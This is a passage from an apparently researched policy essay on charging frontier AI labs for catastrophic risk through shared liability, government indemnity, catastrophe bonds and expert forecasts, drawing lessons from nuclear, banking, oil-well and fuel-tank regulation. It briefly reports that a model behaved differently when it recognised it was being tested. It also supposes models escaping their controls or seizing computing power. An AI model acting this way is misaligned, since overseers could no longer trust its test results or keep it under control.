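Any improvement would have to come from pressure by the other labs. The lab in the first example has $100 billion to lose and can halve a 1 percent yearly risk for $2 billion. Halving the risk would save it $500 million a year, so it would lose $1.5 billion by paying for the precaution alone. If four rivals would each owe $75 billion after a catastrophe, the precaution would also save each of them $375 million a year, or $1.5 billion in total. The five labs would then break even if they shared the cost.

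Such a bargain would be hard to negotiate, and rivals would have to verify that the lab complied. Friedman's more plausible example is safety software that costs little to copy. A lab now has little reason to give such software to competitors, but it would have more if it had to pay for their disasters. A shorter version of the proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares the mutual insurers that labs might form in response with those of large American law firms.

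Friedman intends the formula to reward safer labs with smaller shares, but computing power, model size and revenue only measure a lab's size. A lab that spent an extra month on testing would owe as much as one that did not, so the formula would also need a measure of safeguards.

Friedman suggests that it might sometimes be wise to let the responsible lab survive, for example if it were close to a major safety breakthrough or if a less scrupulous company might buy its technology. But its rivals would then start paying before it had run out of money, which would weaken its reason to be careful. Friedman would reduce this effect by treating the rivals' payments as loans that the lab had to repay.

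### The nuclear precedent

The United States has tried versions of most of these schemes for nuclear power. In the 1950s electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers did not want to cover a technology with no accident record. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved this by requiring operators to buy $60 million of liability insurance from a pool of insurers, committing the government to pay up to $500 million more, and limiting total liability to $560 million.

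The government charged operators very little for this promise. The yearly fee was $30 per megawatt of heat output, or $90,000 for a 3,000-megawatt reactor. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) observes that an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller reactor, not by running it more carefully.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's layer with a retrospective premium, which every operator must pay if an accident at any plant exhausts the first layer of insurance. The maximum was originally $5 million per reactor. Today the first layer is $500 million, and operators could owe up to $158 million for each of about 95 reactors, which adds roughly $15 billion. Operators have to pay at most about $25 million per reactor in any year, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for all the money. Operators owe nothing above the total,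 and Congress has promised only to consider further help.

The first serious test came on March 28, 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

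Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was well within the first layer, so other operators paid no retrospective premium, and they have paid none since. They still suffered from the backlash against the whole industry.

In December 1979 the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and spread lessons from accidents. The following year it set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). A company must belong to INPO to buy insurance from NEIL, and INPO's inspections help determine its premium. INPO works mainly through peer pressure, but Trout recounts that it once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the arrangement an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

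Trout concludes from this history that Friedman's scheme may not be enough. Operators had shared liability from 1975, but they built strong institutions only after a disaster and after they began paying premiums in advance. The evidence for this is thin. Shared liability had existed for only four years before the disaster, and $5 million per reactor was too little to make a company investigate other operators. NEIL was also not the first mutual, since several electricity companies had founded one in 1973 to insure damage to their own plants.

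The case for preferring mutuals to ordinary insurers is also weaker than it looks. Trout notes that at the time of the accident, Three Mile Island had liability insurance from the ordinary insurers' pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. But NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual, mainly covers operators' own losses, such as damaged reactors and replacement electricity. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what insurers paid to other people, so nuclear operators had a strong selfish reason to prevent accidents. An AI lab might have less reason to do so, because a catastrophe could ruin other people and leave the lab's data centers intact.

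The insurers' pool still covers liability to outsiders. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects every site and adds a surcharge for plants that perform badly. Its surcharges broadly match the safety assessments of INPO and the federal regulator. The pool's work is better evidence for compulsory liability insurance than anything NEIL has done, though nobody knows how many accidents the inspections have prevented.

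Competition is another important difference. In 1979 most American electricity companies had local monopolies, and state regulators let them recover approved costs from customers. An operator could therefore share a safety improvement with another company without losing customers to it, while a frontier lab that did the same might lose some. Nuclear companies also faced a federal regulator that could close a plant, and INPO's influence depended partly on that threat.

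Shared reputation can discourage openness. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the trial began to reveal embarrassing facts about both companies. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed them to settle. A mutual insurer owned by AI labs could be just as tempted to keep an investigation private.

### A government indemnity with risk-based fees

Trout's 2024 proposal would avoid the problem with the flat nuclear fee by charging each AI lab based on its expected harm. A lab would pay the fee before training a model above a set level of computing power, and the government would then cover any disaster damage that private insurers could not.

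The fee rewards care more than the other schemes do. In effect, it is the tax on expected harm that Shavell described, plus a promise to pay victims. If the fee matched the risk, the $2 billion precaution in the first example would save the lab $5 billion a year, even if the lab had nothing to lose in a disaster. Containment that halved the damage would save the same amount.

A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. Independent experts and the labs would estimate the probabilities in a survey designed to reward honest answers. But Trout's sample question asks for the chance of disaster from any model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based only on those answers would be the same for a careful lab and a careless one, a fault Trout finds in the nuclear fee. To avoid this, the survey would also have to ask about each lab's safeguards.

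Charging for each training run would also let a lab pay the fee, release the model with strong safeguards and remove them six months later to win customers. It would owe nothing more until its next large run. Because the government would pay for the disaster, the lab would also have less reason to take precautions that the survey's experts could not see. Yearly fees based on how the lab was using its models would reduce both problems.

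Trout would spend the money on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with many supporters. The formula takes the square root of each lab's contribution, adds the roots together and squares the result. If four labs each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one lab gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. Labs would therefore have a reason to support research that helped all of them. But taxpayers would still have to compensate victims, because the money would have been spent on research.

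The greatest danger is political, because labs would lobby for lower fees and governments have a poor record of resisting such pressure. Trout notes in a later article that the federal flood insurance program has had trouble charging enough and that the terrorism program makes no attempt to match its charges to risk. If an AI program charged $1 billion for a $10 billion risk, it would turn implicit government backing into a legal promise while leaving most of the subsidy in place.

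*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes that the government cover the largest losses, but private money would pay first. Labs would have to buy liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover extreme events. This would spare the government small claims, but it would do little about tail risk unless careless labs were charged more for the federal reinsurance, because it covers the losses that labs now have the least reason to prevent.

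### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises the money before the disaster. Investors put cash into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the lab pays them interest each year. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the cash goes toward the damage and the investors lose it. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Victims would not have to depend on an insurer or a rival lab being able to pay.

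AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds for AI disasters, with a surcharge based on the lab's score on an independent safety index. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year. They would want 2 percent to cover that loss and another 8 to 12 percent for taking an uncertain risk, so the lab would pay 10 to 14 percent. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of bonds.

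Even $500 million would cover only 2.5 percent of the $20 billion attack and 0.05 percent of the trillion-dollar one. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory. The surcharge would also be too small to change a large lab's behavior, because a lab paying $10 million a year could save at most that amount by improving its safety score.

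Larger bonds would give labs more reason to manipulate the index. If labs chose and paid the people who scored them, the index could be as unreliable as the credit ratings on mortgage securities before 2008.

The bond also needs a clear rule for when investors lose their money. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate, but victims might wait years. Using a measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorized control of a set amount of computing power, would be faster but might not match the harm. The bond could also pay out when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments over which lab was responsible but weakens each lab's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside after a measurable event and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

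AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than labs or regulators had assumed. But many investors might refuse simply because an AI disaster, unlike most hurricanes, could crash the stock market, and they would not want a bond that lost its value on the same day as their technology shares.

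## Can the risk be measured well enough to set the charge?

Anyone who wants to charge a lab for tail risk has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. For a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, the fair charge is $100 million a year if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 and $10 billion if it is 1 in 100. No lab has caused such a disaster, so regulators cannot work out the chance by counting past cases.

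| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Fair yearly charge | Yearly value to society of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Suppose a safety measure costs $500 million a year and halves the risk. At the lowest probability in the table, the measure costs more than it saves. It breaks even at 1 in 1,000 and saves much more than it costs at 1 in 100. A regulator deciding whether to require the measure needs to know only whether the probability is above 1 in 1,000, but setting a fee takes a more exact estimate.

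Current forecasts vary even more widely than the figures in the table. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, which implies a charge of $3 billion for a trillion-dollar harm. But the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, which implies charges from $50 million to $10 billion.

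### From a forecast to a lab's bill

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. That forecast includes laboratory leaks and attacks that involve no AI, and AI labs should pay only for the risk their models add. The figure rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If the epidemic did $1 trillion of harm, the 1.2-point increase would add $12 billion a year to society's expected loss. Four labs splitting this equally would owe $3 billion each, but the forecast covers the whole world, so it gives no basis for charging a careless lab more than a careful one.

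Estimates of how much precautions help are more useful for that purpose. The same study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that safeguards reduced the experts' estimate of the risk from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent, a cut of about two-thirds. If the experts were right about that proportion, a two-thirds discount for the safeguards would be fair even if the true risk were a tenth of what they thought.

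The size of the harm is as uncertain as its probability. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics started by a lone attacker or a very small group. The model estimates how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti concluded that AI able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning could raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, with the higher figure plausibly anywhere from 0.15 to 13 percent. An epidemic could kill between 100,000 and 10 million people.

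The increase amounts to about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion, or about $8 million per death. If the harm were $1 trillion, the same increase in probability would justify a charge of only $8.5 billion. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave similar or somewhat lower central estimates, though their agreement is weaker support than independent forecasts would be.

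A larger survey has the same difficulty with severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, or about 4.7 percent a year. A catastrophe could mean more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths. A $100 billion loss implies a charge of $4.7 billion a year, while a million deaths, valued at $8 million each, would cost $8 trillion and imply a charge of about $380 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues caution that the answers summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

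### Forecasts that can be checked

Forecasts of rare attacks are hard to score even after the forecast period ends. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for US Senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so whether one occurred depends on what counts as an attack. Even with an agreed definition, a single outcome could not have shown whether 50 percent was accurate.

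Parry and colleagues had a better test, because their respondents also predicted the result of a laboratory trial. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others also had AI models. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, with a median of 40 percent for the AI group.

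Learning the trial's result brought the forecasters closer together and lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, which would reduce the implied charge from $3 billion to $2 billion. But before learning the result, even the 15 people who had predicted the trial best disagreed widely about outbreak risk. The middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, which implies charges from $100 million to more than $7 billion.

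Such evidence also goes out of date quickly as new models are released. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes that four frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable. Labs often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they rely on quicker tests, such as sets of expert questions. These tests could help rule out danger when models scored below human experts. By early 2025, however, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, and a high score does not show that a novice could use the model to make a virus.

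METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than 0.1 percent of a $3 billion charge. Its result could still have understated the danger, because 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, and doing so might have helped them find mistakes in their experiments. METR also limits the proposal to releases that a lab can reverse, such as a model it runs itself, where it can tighten the safeguards later. This excludes models that people have downloaded, because the lab cannot recall them.

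Labs' risk assessments mostly sort models into danger categories and do not estimate a yearly probability of harm. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra in cybersecurity determined which safeguards the company required, but a regulator could not use it to choose between a $100 million charge and a $10 billion one. A lab can also underestimate the risk, as OpenAI did with the model that broke into Hugging Face.

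### Paying experts to be honest

Trout proposes a government indemnity with fees based on an expert survey that uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents choose an answer and predict how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose experts must place the yearly risk below 0.1 percent, between 0.1 and 1 percent, or above 1 percent. If 30 percent choose the highest band but the group predicted that 20 percent would, that answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.41. If 20 percent choose the lowest band but the group predicted 30 percent, that answer scores about −0.41. People who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it than people who don't hold it, so they should expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicted.

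*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) found that the method made people more honest in large surveys where the researchers knew roughly how honest answers would be distributed. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that respondents who collude can earn at least as much as honest ones. The method also works only with a fixed set of answers, such as ranges of probability, and a result of "between 0.1 and 1 percent" would leave the charge for a trillion-dollar harm anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion.

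An AI lab would have an unusually strong motive to lie, since lowering the estimate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would save it $9 billion a year. Trout suggests ignoring a lab's own answers when calculating its fee and making independent experts the great majority of respondents. A lab could still exaggerate its rivals' risks to raise their fees. Trout would also stop participants from surveying experts shortly beforehand, because the method depends on people using their private opinions to predict the group's answers. Existing public forecasts could weaken the method in the same way. Honest answers can also be inaccurate. The virologists had no obvious reason to lie about the laboratory trial, but they were still wrong by a factor of almost eight.

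### Putting a price on imagined disasters

The American terrorism insurance program estimates damage from events that have never happened. Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers to calculate what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud company (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Insurers get the exact location and an assumption about how soon cloud service returns. They estimate property damage, lost business and disability claims, and how much the government would have to pay.

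Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and more than 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond. An AI version could reveal losses that a lab overlooked, such as the cost to hospitals of an attack on a cloud company. It would also give officials and insurers practice working together before a disaster.

But the insurers assume the attack occurs and then estimate the damage, so the exercise does not provide the probability of an attack. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting discipline would reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes. Underwriting alone would not do this, because an insurer can carefully price an almost impossible event. The damage estimates are also largely untested, because no attack on the scale of the worst scenarios has occurred since then. One modeled attack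 on nuclear plants would cost more than $240 billion, and an AI disaster that spread between systems or countries could be even harder to model.

### How insurers have judged rare disasters

Unlike survey respondents, insurers lose money if they charge too little. Trout reviews how they handled four kinds of catastrophe.

| Risk | How insurers treated it | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | Premiums implied serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years | Closer to the accident record than the official estimate of once in 20,000 |
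| Cyberattacks | They modeled large attacks but limited and excluded many losses | Stayed profitable through the major attacks of 2017 |
| Pandemics | Life insurers modeled them, but insurers of lost business did not foresee long lockdowns | Life insurers coped fairly well, while the others took heavy losses |
| Terrorism | Ordinary American business policies usually covered it at no extra charge | The September 11 attacks caught them unprepared |

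Trout concludes from this record that insurers price risks competently when they recognize them, even with little data, but fail badly when they don't. Some insurers that covered lost business thought they had excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them. Insurers could try to price an engineered epidemic or an attack on the power grid, since these are at least recognized dangers, but the premium would still leave out any failure that nobody has imagined.

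The nuclear case is the best evidence that insurers can estimate risk better than official experts, but it also shows how rough their estimates are. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies serious core damage once every four years, and the official figure once every 200. A 1992 study of accident data favored the insurers' figure. But American reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt, when the insurers' figure would have implied about ten. Plants may have become safer, and the 1981 study inferred the insurers' figure from premiums, which can include a margin for profit and uncertainty.

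Trout thinks estimates of catastrophic losses in cyber insurance, where claims are common, may differ about tenfold even after adjusting for definitions. AI insurers have far fewer claims to learn from. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research group, assessed generative AI against nine criteria that the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner proposed in 1982. Five concern whether insurers can calculate and bear the risk: whether losses are random, how large the worst and average losses would be, how often losses occur, and whether the insurer knows enough about its client. The others concern affordable premiums, adequate coverage limits, public policy and the law.

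The Geneva Association found that generative AI fails three of the traditional criteria for insurability: the maximum loss is too large, the average loss is too large, and clients have too much information that insurers lack. The association calls its ratings subjective, and it mainly considered businesses that use AI, whose typical losses include bad advice and copyright claims. Catastrophes at frontier labs would be harder to insure on all three counts.

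A government that only taxed risk would not need enough money to pay for the maximum loss, but it would still have to estimate that loss, and it would know less than the lab about the lab's precautions. Allen points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify clients' security. Allen proposes that governments license independent organizations to check how companies manage AI. These checks would be more useful for setting a risk-based charge than another survey of experts, because they would help distinguish one lab from another.

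### What happens when money depends on the estimate

A measure that works well in research may fail once a lower score saves money. After 2007, large German banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against a loan, but supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. Two banks might therefore estimate the same company's chance of default in the same year, while only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate.

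*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) found that banks reported default probabilities 22 to 29 percent lower for loans whose capital requirements depended on those estimates. Had the rules used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. The banks also charged higher interest on them than on loans outside the model-based system, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. The understatement was larger at banks that were short of capital.

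Bankers did not necessarily falsify anything. Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in a bank's risk estimate when an existing loan moved to the new system. Underestimation was worst among loans made after the reform, which suggests that the new incentives had made the banks' risk models less reliable. An AI lab could similarly understate risk by choosing tests on which its models looked safe, or by putting little effort into finding the worst a model could do.

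Researchers caught the banks because thousands of companies had defaulted. A lab that reported a 0.75 percent yearly risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe when the true risk was 1 percent would save $2.5 billion a year in charges. Nobody could detect the understatement from the lab's record, because the chance of a century without a catastrophe is 37 percent at the true risk and 47 percent at the reported one.

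Safety tests can also mislead because a model may behave differently if it recognizes them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes written during tests that it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model sometimes behaved worse. A good score can therefore overstate how safe a model will be in ordinary use, even if the lab has not cheated. Regulators could reduce the problem by having outsiders choose tests that resemble real work, and by comparing the results with records of how the model behaves for customers.

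Behn and colleagues cite the argument that a crude rule can work better than a sophisticated one if regulators cannot detect cheating. For AI, this favors a few broad fee bands based on facts an inspector can check, such as who has access to a model and which safeguards are running. The fee would give labs no reason to reduce risk within a band, but they would also gain less by understating their risk.

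### Charging for near misses

Under Weil's proposal, a court would wait until a lab had caused a smaller accident and then charge it for the catastrophe it had risked. The court would at least be studying a real failure instead of a hypothetical one. Suppose a model escapes its controls and shuts down a hospital network, doing $50 million of damage. If the jury decides that the same failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, it could add $1 billion in punitive damages.

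But the jury would face the same range of probabilities as everyone else. The extra award would be $100 million at a probability of 1 in 10,000 and $10 billion at 1 in 100. Each side would hire experts to defend the figure that suited it. Trout expects courts' estimates to be erratic and to miss much of the available information, and thinks a lab might consider it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on better safeguards.

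Trout also doubts that the awards would be constitutional. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and $1 billion is 20 times the damage to the hospitals. Some catastrophes might happen without a smaller version first, so courts would have no chance to charge for them. Labs would also have a strong motive to hide near misses, which are among the best evidence about the risk. A yearly fee avoids creating that motive if the amount does not rise after an honest report.

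Regulators could still use near misses to improve a fee set in advance. If investigators found that the same safeguard had failed at three labs, a regulator could raise the fee for relying on it without deciding how close each incident had come to catastrophe. Labs would have to report incidents in enough detail for outsiders to compare them.

### Harms that no payment can repair

No payment can compensate someone who has died, though money can replace a power station. Courts award relatives money for lost income and companionship. Governments also put a value on reducing the risk of death, to decide which safety rules are worthwhile, and Righetti's figure of about $8 million per death is meant for that use. A fee based on it could still persuade a lab to prevent an epidemic.

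Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Estimates of its probability differ even more than those for epidemics, partly because they depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median estimate for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 percent, with the audience at a Harvard event, whose median was about 50 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question the researchers answered set no deadline, so neither figure translates directly into a yearly charge.

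A precise estimate may not be necessary. At $8 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a $64 quadrillion loss, without counting future generations. A 1 in 1 million yearly chance of extinction would then justify a fee of $64 billion, about four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $640 billion, which no lab could pay. As the estimated risk rises, a fair fee soon amounts to a ban, so the regulator is really deciding whether to allow the activity at all. Insurance and reserves would be useless to the victims, and Trout notes that governments could not pay damages for extinction either. Any money a government collected would help only if spent on prevention beforehand.

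## Have such requirements worked elsewhere, and how were they evaded?

Texas and Michigan both had fewer environmental accidents after they made firms show that someone could pay for the damage they might do. Higher capital requirements for banks had more mixed results. Many banks complied by lending less or by counting more of what they already owned as capital, and lenders outside the rules took over part of the business. Frontier labs would have similar ways around a rule, and they could move their software out of a regulator's jurisdiction more easily than an oil company could move a well.

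### Did higher requirements raise banks' capital?

A new capital rule usually applies to every bank in a country at once, so researchers have no unaffected banks to compare them with. An exception was in October 2011, when the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, told 61 banks to raise their core capital from 5 to 9 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of June 2012. Core capital consists mainly of shareholders' money and retained profits. In each country the authority picked the largest banks until they covered half of the banking sector, so the rule might apply to a medium-sized bank in one country but not in another.

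*Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Mosk 2018) describes a study by Mosk, Reint Gropp and two other economists that compared similar banks inside and outside the exercise. The selected banks raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the others. But capital grew by about 19 percent in both groups, so the rule apparently brought in no extra capital. Instead, the selected banks reduced their risk-weighted assets. A bank with $7 of capital for every $100 of these assets can reach a 9 percent ratio by raising another $2 or by shrinking the assets to about $78.

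Mosk and the other researchers also compared loans that different banks made to the same company, to rule out lower demand from borrowers as the explanation. The selected banks cut their supply of syndicated loans, which several lenders fund together, by 17 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Companies that had depended heavily on the selected banks then grew more slowly than other companies. Their growth was 4 percentage points lower in assets, 6 points lower in investment and 5 points lower in sales.

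Some of the improvement in capital ratios existed only on paper. Before calculating a bank's ratio, regulators deduct items that are less useful for absorbing losses, such as goodwill, the amount a bank paid for another company above the value of its assets. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, found that the average selected bank raised its ratio by 2.02 points between 2010 and 2012. Smaller deductions accounted for 0.80 points, lower risk-weighted assets for 0.61 and new equity for 0.60. National authorities helped, for example by turning banks' expected future tax savings into government-guaranteed tax credits. The cost of insuring the selected banks' debt against default changed no more than for other banks, which suggests investors did not consider them safer.

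Mosk recommends that regulators set the dollar amount of capital that banks must raise, as American regulators did in 2009, instead of a ratio. For a frontier lab, the better choice depends on the rule's purpose. If regulators want to slow risky work, a ratio can serve that purpose, because a lab can meet it by doing less of that work. If they want money for victims, a ratio is less reliable. A lab that halved its computing to cut its required reserve from $14 billion to $7 billion might be less likely to cause a disaster, but the victims of any disaster it did cause would have half as much to collect.

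### How much lending moved outside the rules?

Between 1998 and 2007 Britain's bank regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank, from 8 to 23 percent of risk-weighted assets. It based these requirements mainly on a bank's organization, systems and reporting, and less on recent changes in its loans, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the requirement from that of the bank's own troubles. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* that raising a bank's requirement by one percentage point reduced the growth of its lending to companies by 5.7 to 8 points in total.

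Most banks operating in Britain, however, were branches of foreign banks. They answered to their home regulators, who typically required only 8 percent. When British-regulated banks cut their lending growth by 1 percent because of higher requirements, foreign branches that lent to the same industries increased theirs by about 3 percent. The average branch lent only a fifteenth as much as the average regulated bank, but there were more branches, and together they replaced about a third of the lost lending. The full share was probably larger, because Aiyar and colleagues did not count companies' direct borrowing from abroad or their bond sales.

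Domestic lenders that aren't banks can also escape bank rules. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) studied supervisors' records of large American corporate loans from 1993 to 2014. Several banks owned shares of each loan, so the researchers could compare a bank short of capital with a stronger one that had lent to the same borrower. The weaker bank was more likely to sell its share, and investment funds and other non-banks often bought what banks sold. A fall of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in the banks' capital raised the non-banks' share of a loan by 3.25 percentage points, about 14 percent of its average.

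The new owners were sometimes less dependable. During the 2008 crisis, borrowers had more trouble renewing loans held by non-banks whose own funding could disappear quickly. Irani and colleagues also found that a loan's market price fell more steeply when non-banks held a larger share of it. Tighter rules for banks can therefore move risk to firms that handle it worse.

*Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) attributes about 60 percent of non-banks' growth in American mortgage lending to regulation and about 30 percent to technology. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) found that non-banks replaced banks only in mortgages that were easy to sell to investors, and could not replace them in loans that a lender had to keep and fund itself. In AI, many companies can supply a competent chatbot,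 but few can pay for the data centers needed to train and run a frontier model. Much of the ordinary market might therefore move to companies not covered by a rule before much of the frontier market did.

### Oil wells in Texas

Oil and gas producers are supposed to plug wells they stop using, because unplugged wells can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. A small producer could avoid the expense by going bankrupt and leaving an "orphan" well to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required producers to post a bond, a financial company's promise to pay if the producer does not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the bond's price depended on the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

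The requirement took effect for each producer when it renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose a late one. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) therefore compares the output of producers that already needed a bond with the output of those that did not need one yet. The table gives the main results, with details from the paper's online appendix.

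| Outcome | Change after the bond requirement |
|---|---|
| Share of producers leaving the industry in a year | Up from about 10 to 16 percent |
| Output of the smallest four-fifths of producers | Down 5 percent |
| Orphan wells per lease left by departing producers | Down 65 percent |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down about 23 percent |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases) per active drilling rig | Down 69 percent, or 51 percent relative to Louisiana |

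The evidence on output is especially convincing because small producers' output fell when they became subject to the bond, but not at license renewals in other years. The figures for violations and blowouts are less certain because they compare the years before and after the law passed, and something else might have changed in Texas at the same time. But Boomhower found that the state's other new rules were mostly procedural, and the comparison with Louisiana removes the effect of national trends.

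Much of the improvement came from producers with the worst environmental records leaving the industry and larger producers with better records taking over most of the lost output. Leases changed hands unusually often in the two months before their owners needed a bond. The requirement therefore worked partly by excluding firms, as Shavell's theory of asset requirements predicts.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

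Gas stations store fuel underground, often in steel tanks that rust and leak. In the late 1980s, the federal government began requiring tank owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for cleanup and harm to others. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. Owners typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or condition, and gasoline taxes paid most of the cost. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

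*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states over 14 years. After the switch, leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20 percent relative to the other two states. Over eight years, that amounted to more than 3,000 fewer leaks and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

Private insurers had given owners a reason to replace bad tanks. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The premium savings from a double-walled tank over 30 years had a present value of more than $5,300 at purchase, while the tank cost only about $3,000 extra. Another insurer refused to cover some old steel tanks.

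Owners might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, which would make private insurance look more effective than it was. Yin, Kunreuther and White doubt that this explains the result. Inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of Michigan's facilities each year, an owner who failed to report a suspected leak could be fined $11,000 a day, and buyers usually tested the soil before they bought a station. Fines alone might not have worked as well. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) points out that small firms can escape them by declaring bankruptcy.

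### What frontier AI lacks

Bonds and insurance worked in Texas and Michigan under conditions that frontier AI only partly shares.

| | Oil wells and fuel tanks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents to learn from | Thousands of leaks and violations | Many small failures, some break-ins and no catastrophe |
| Causes | Mostly familiar, such as rust | Partly understood, and different for each new model |
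| Size of the harm | About $125,000 to clean up an average fuel leak | Possibly $1 trillion or more |
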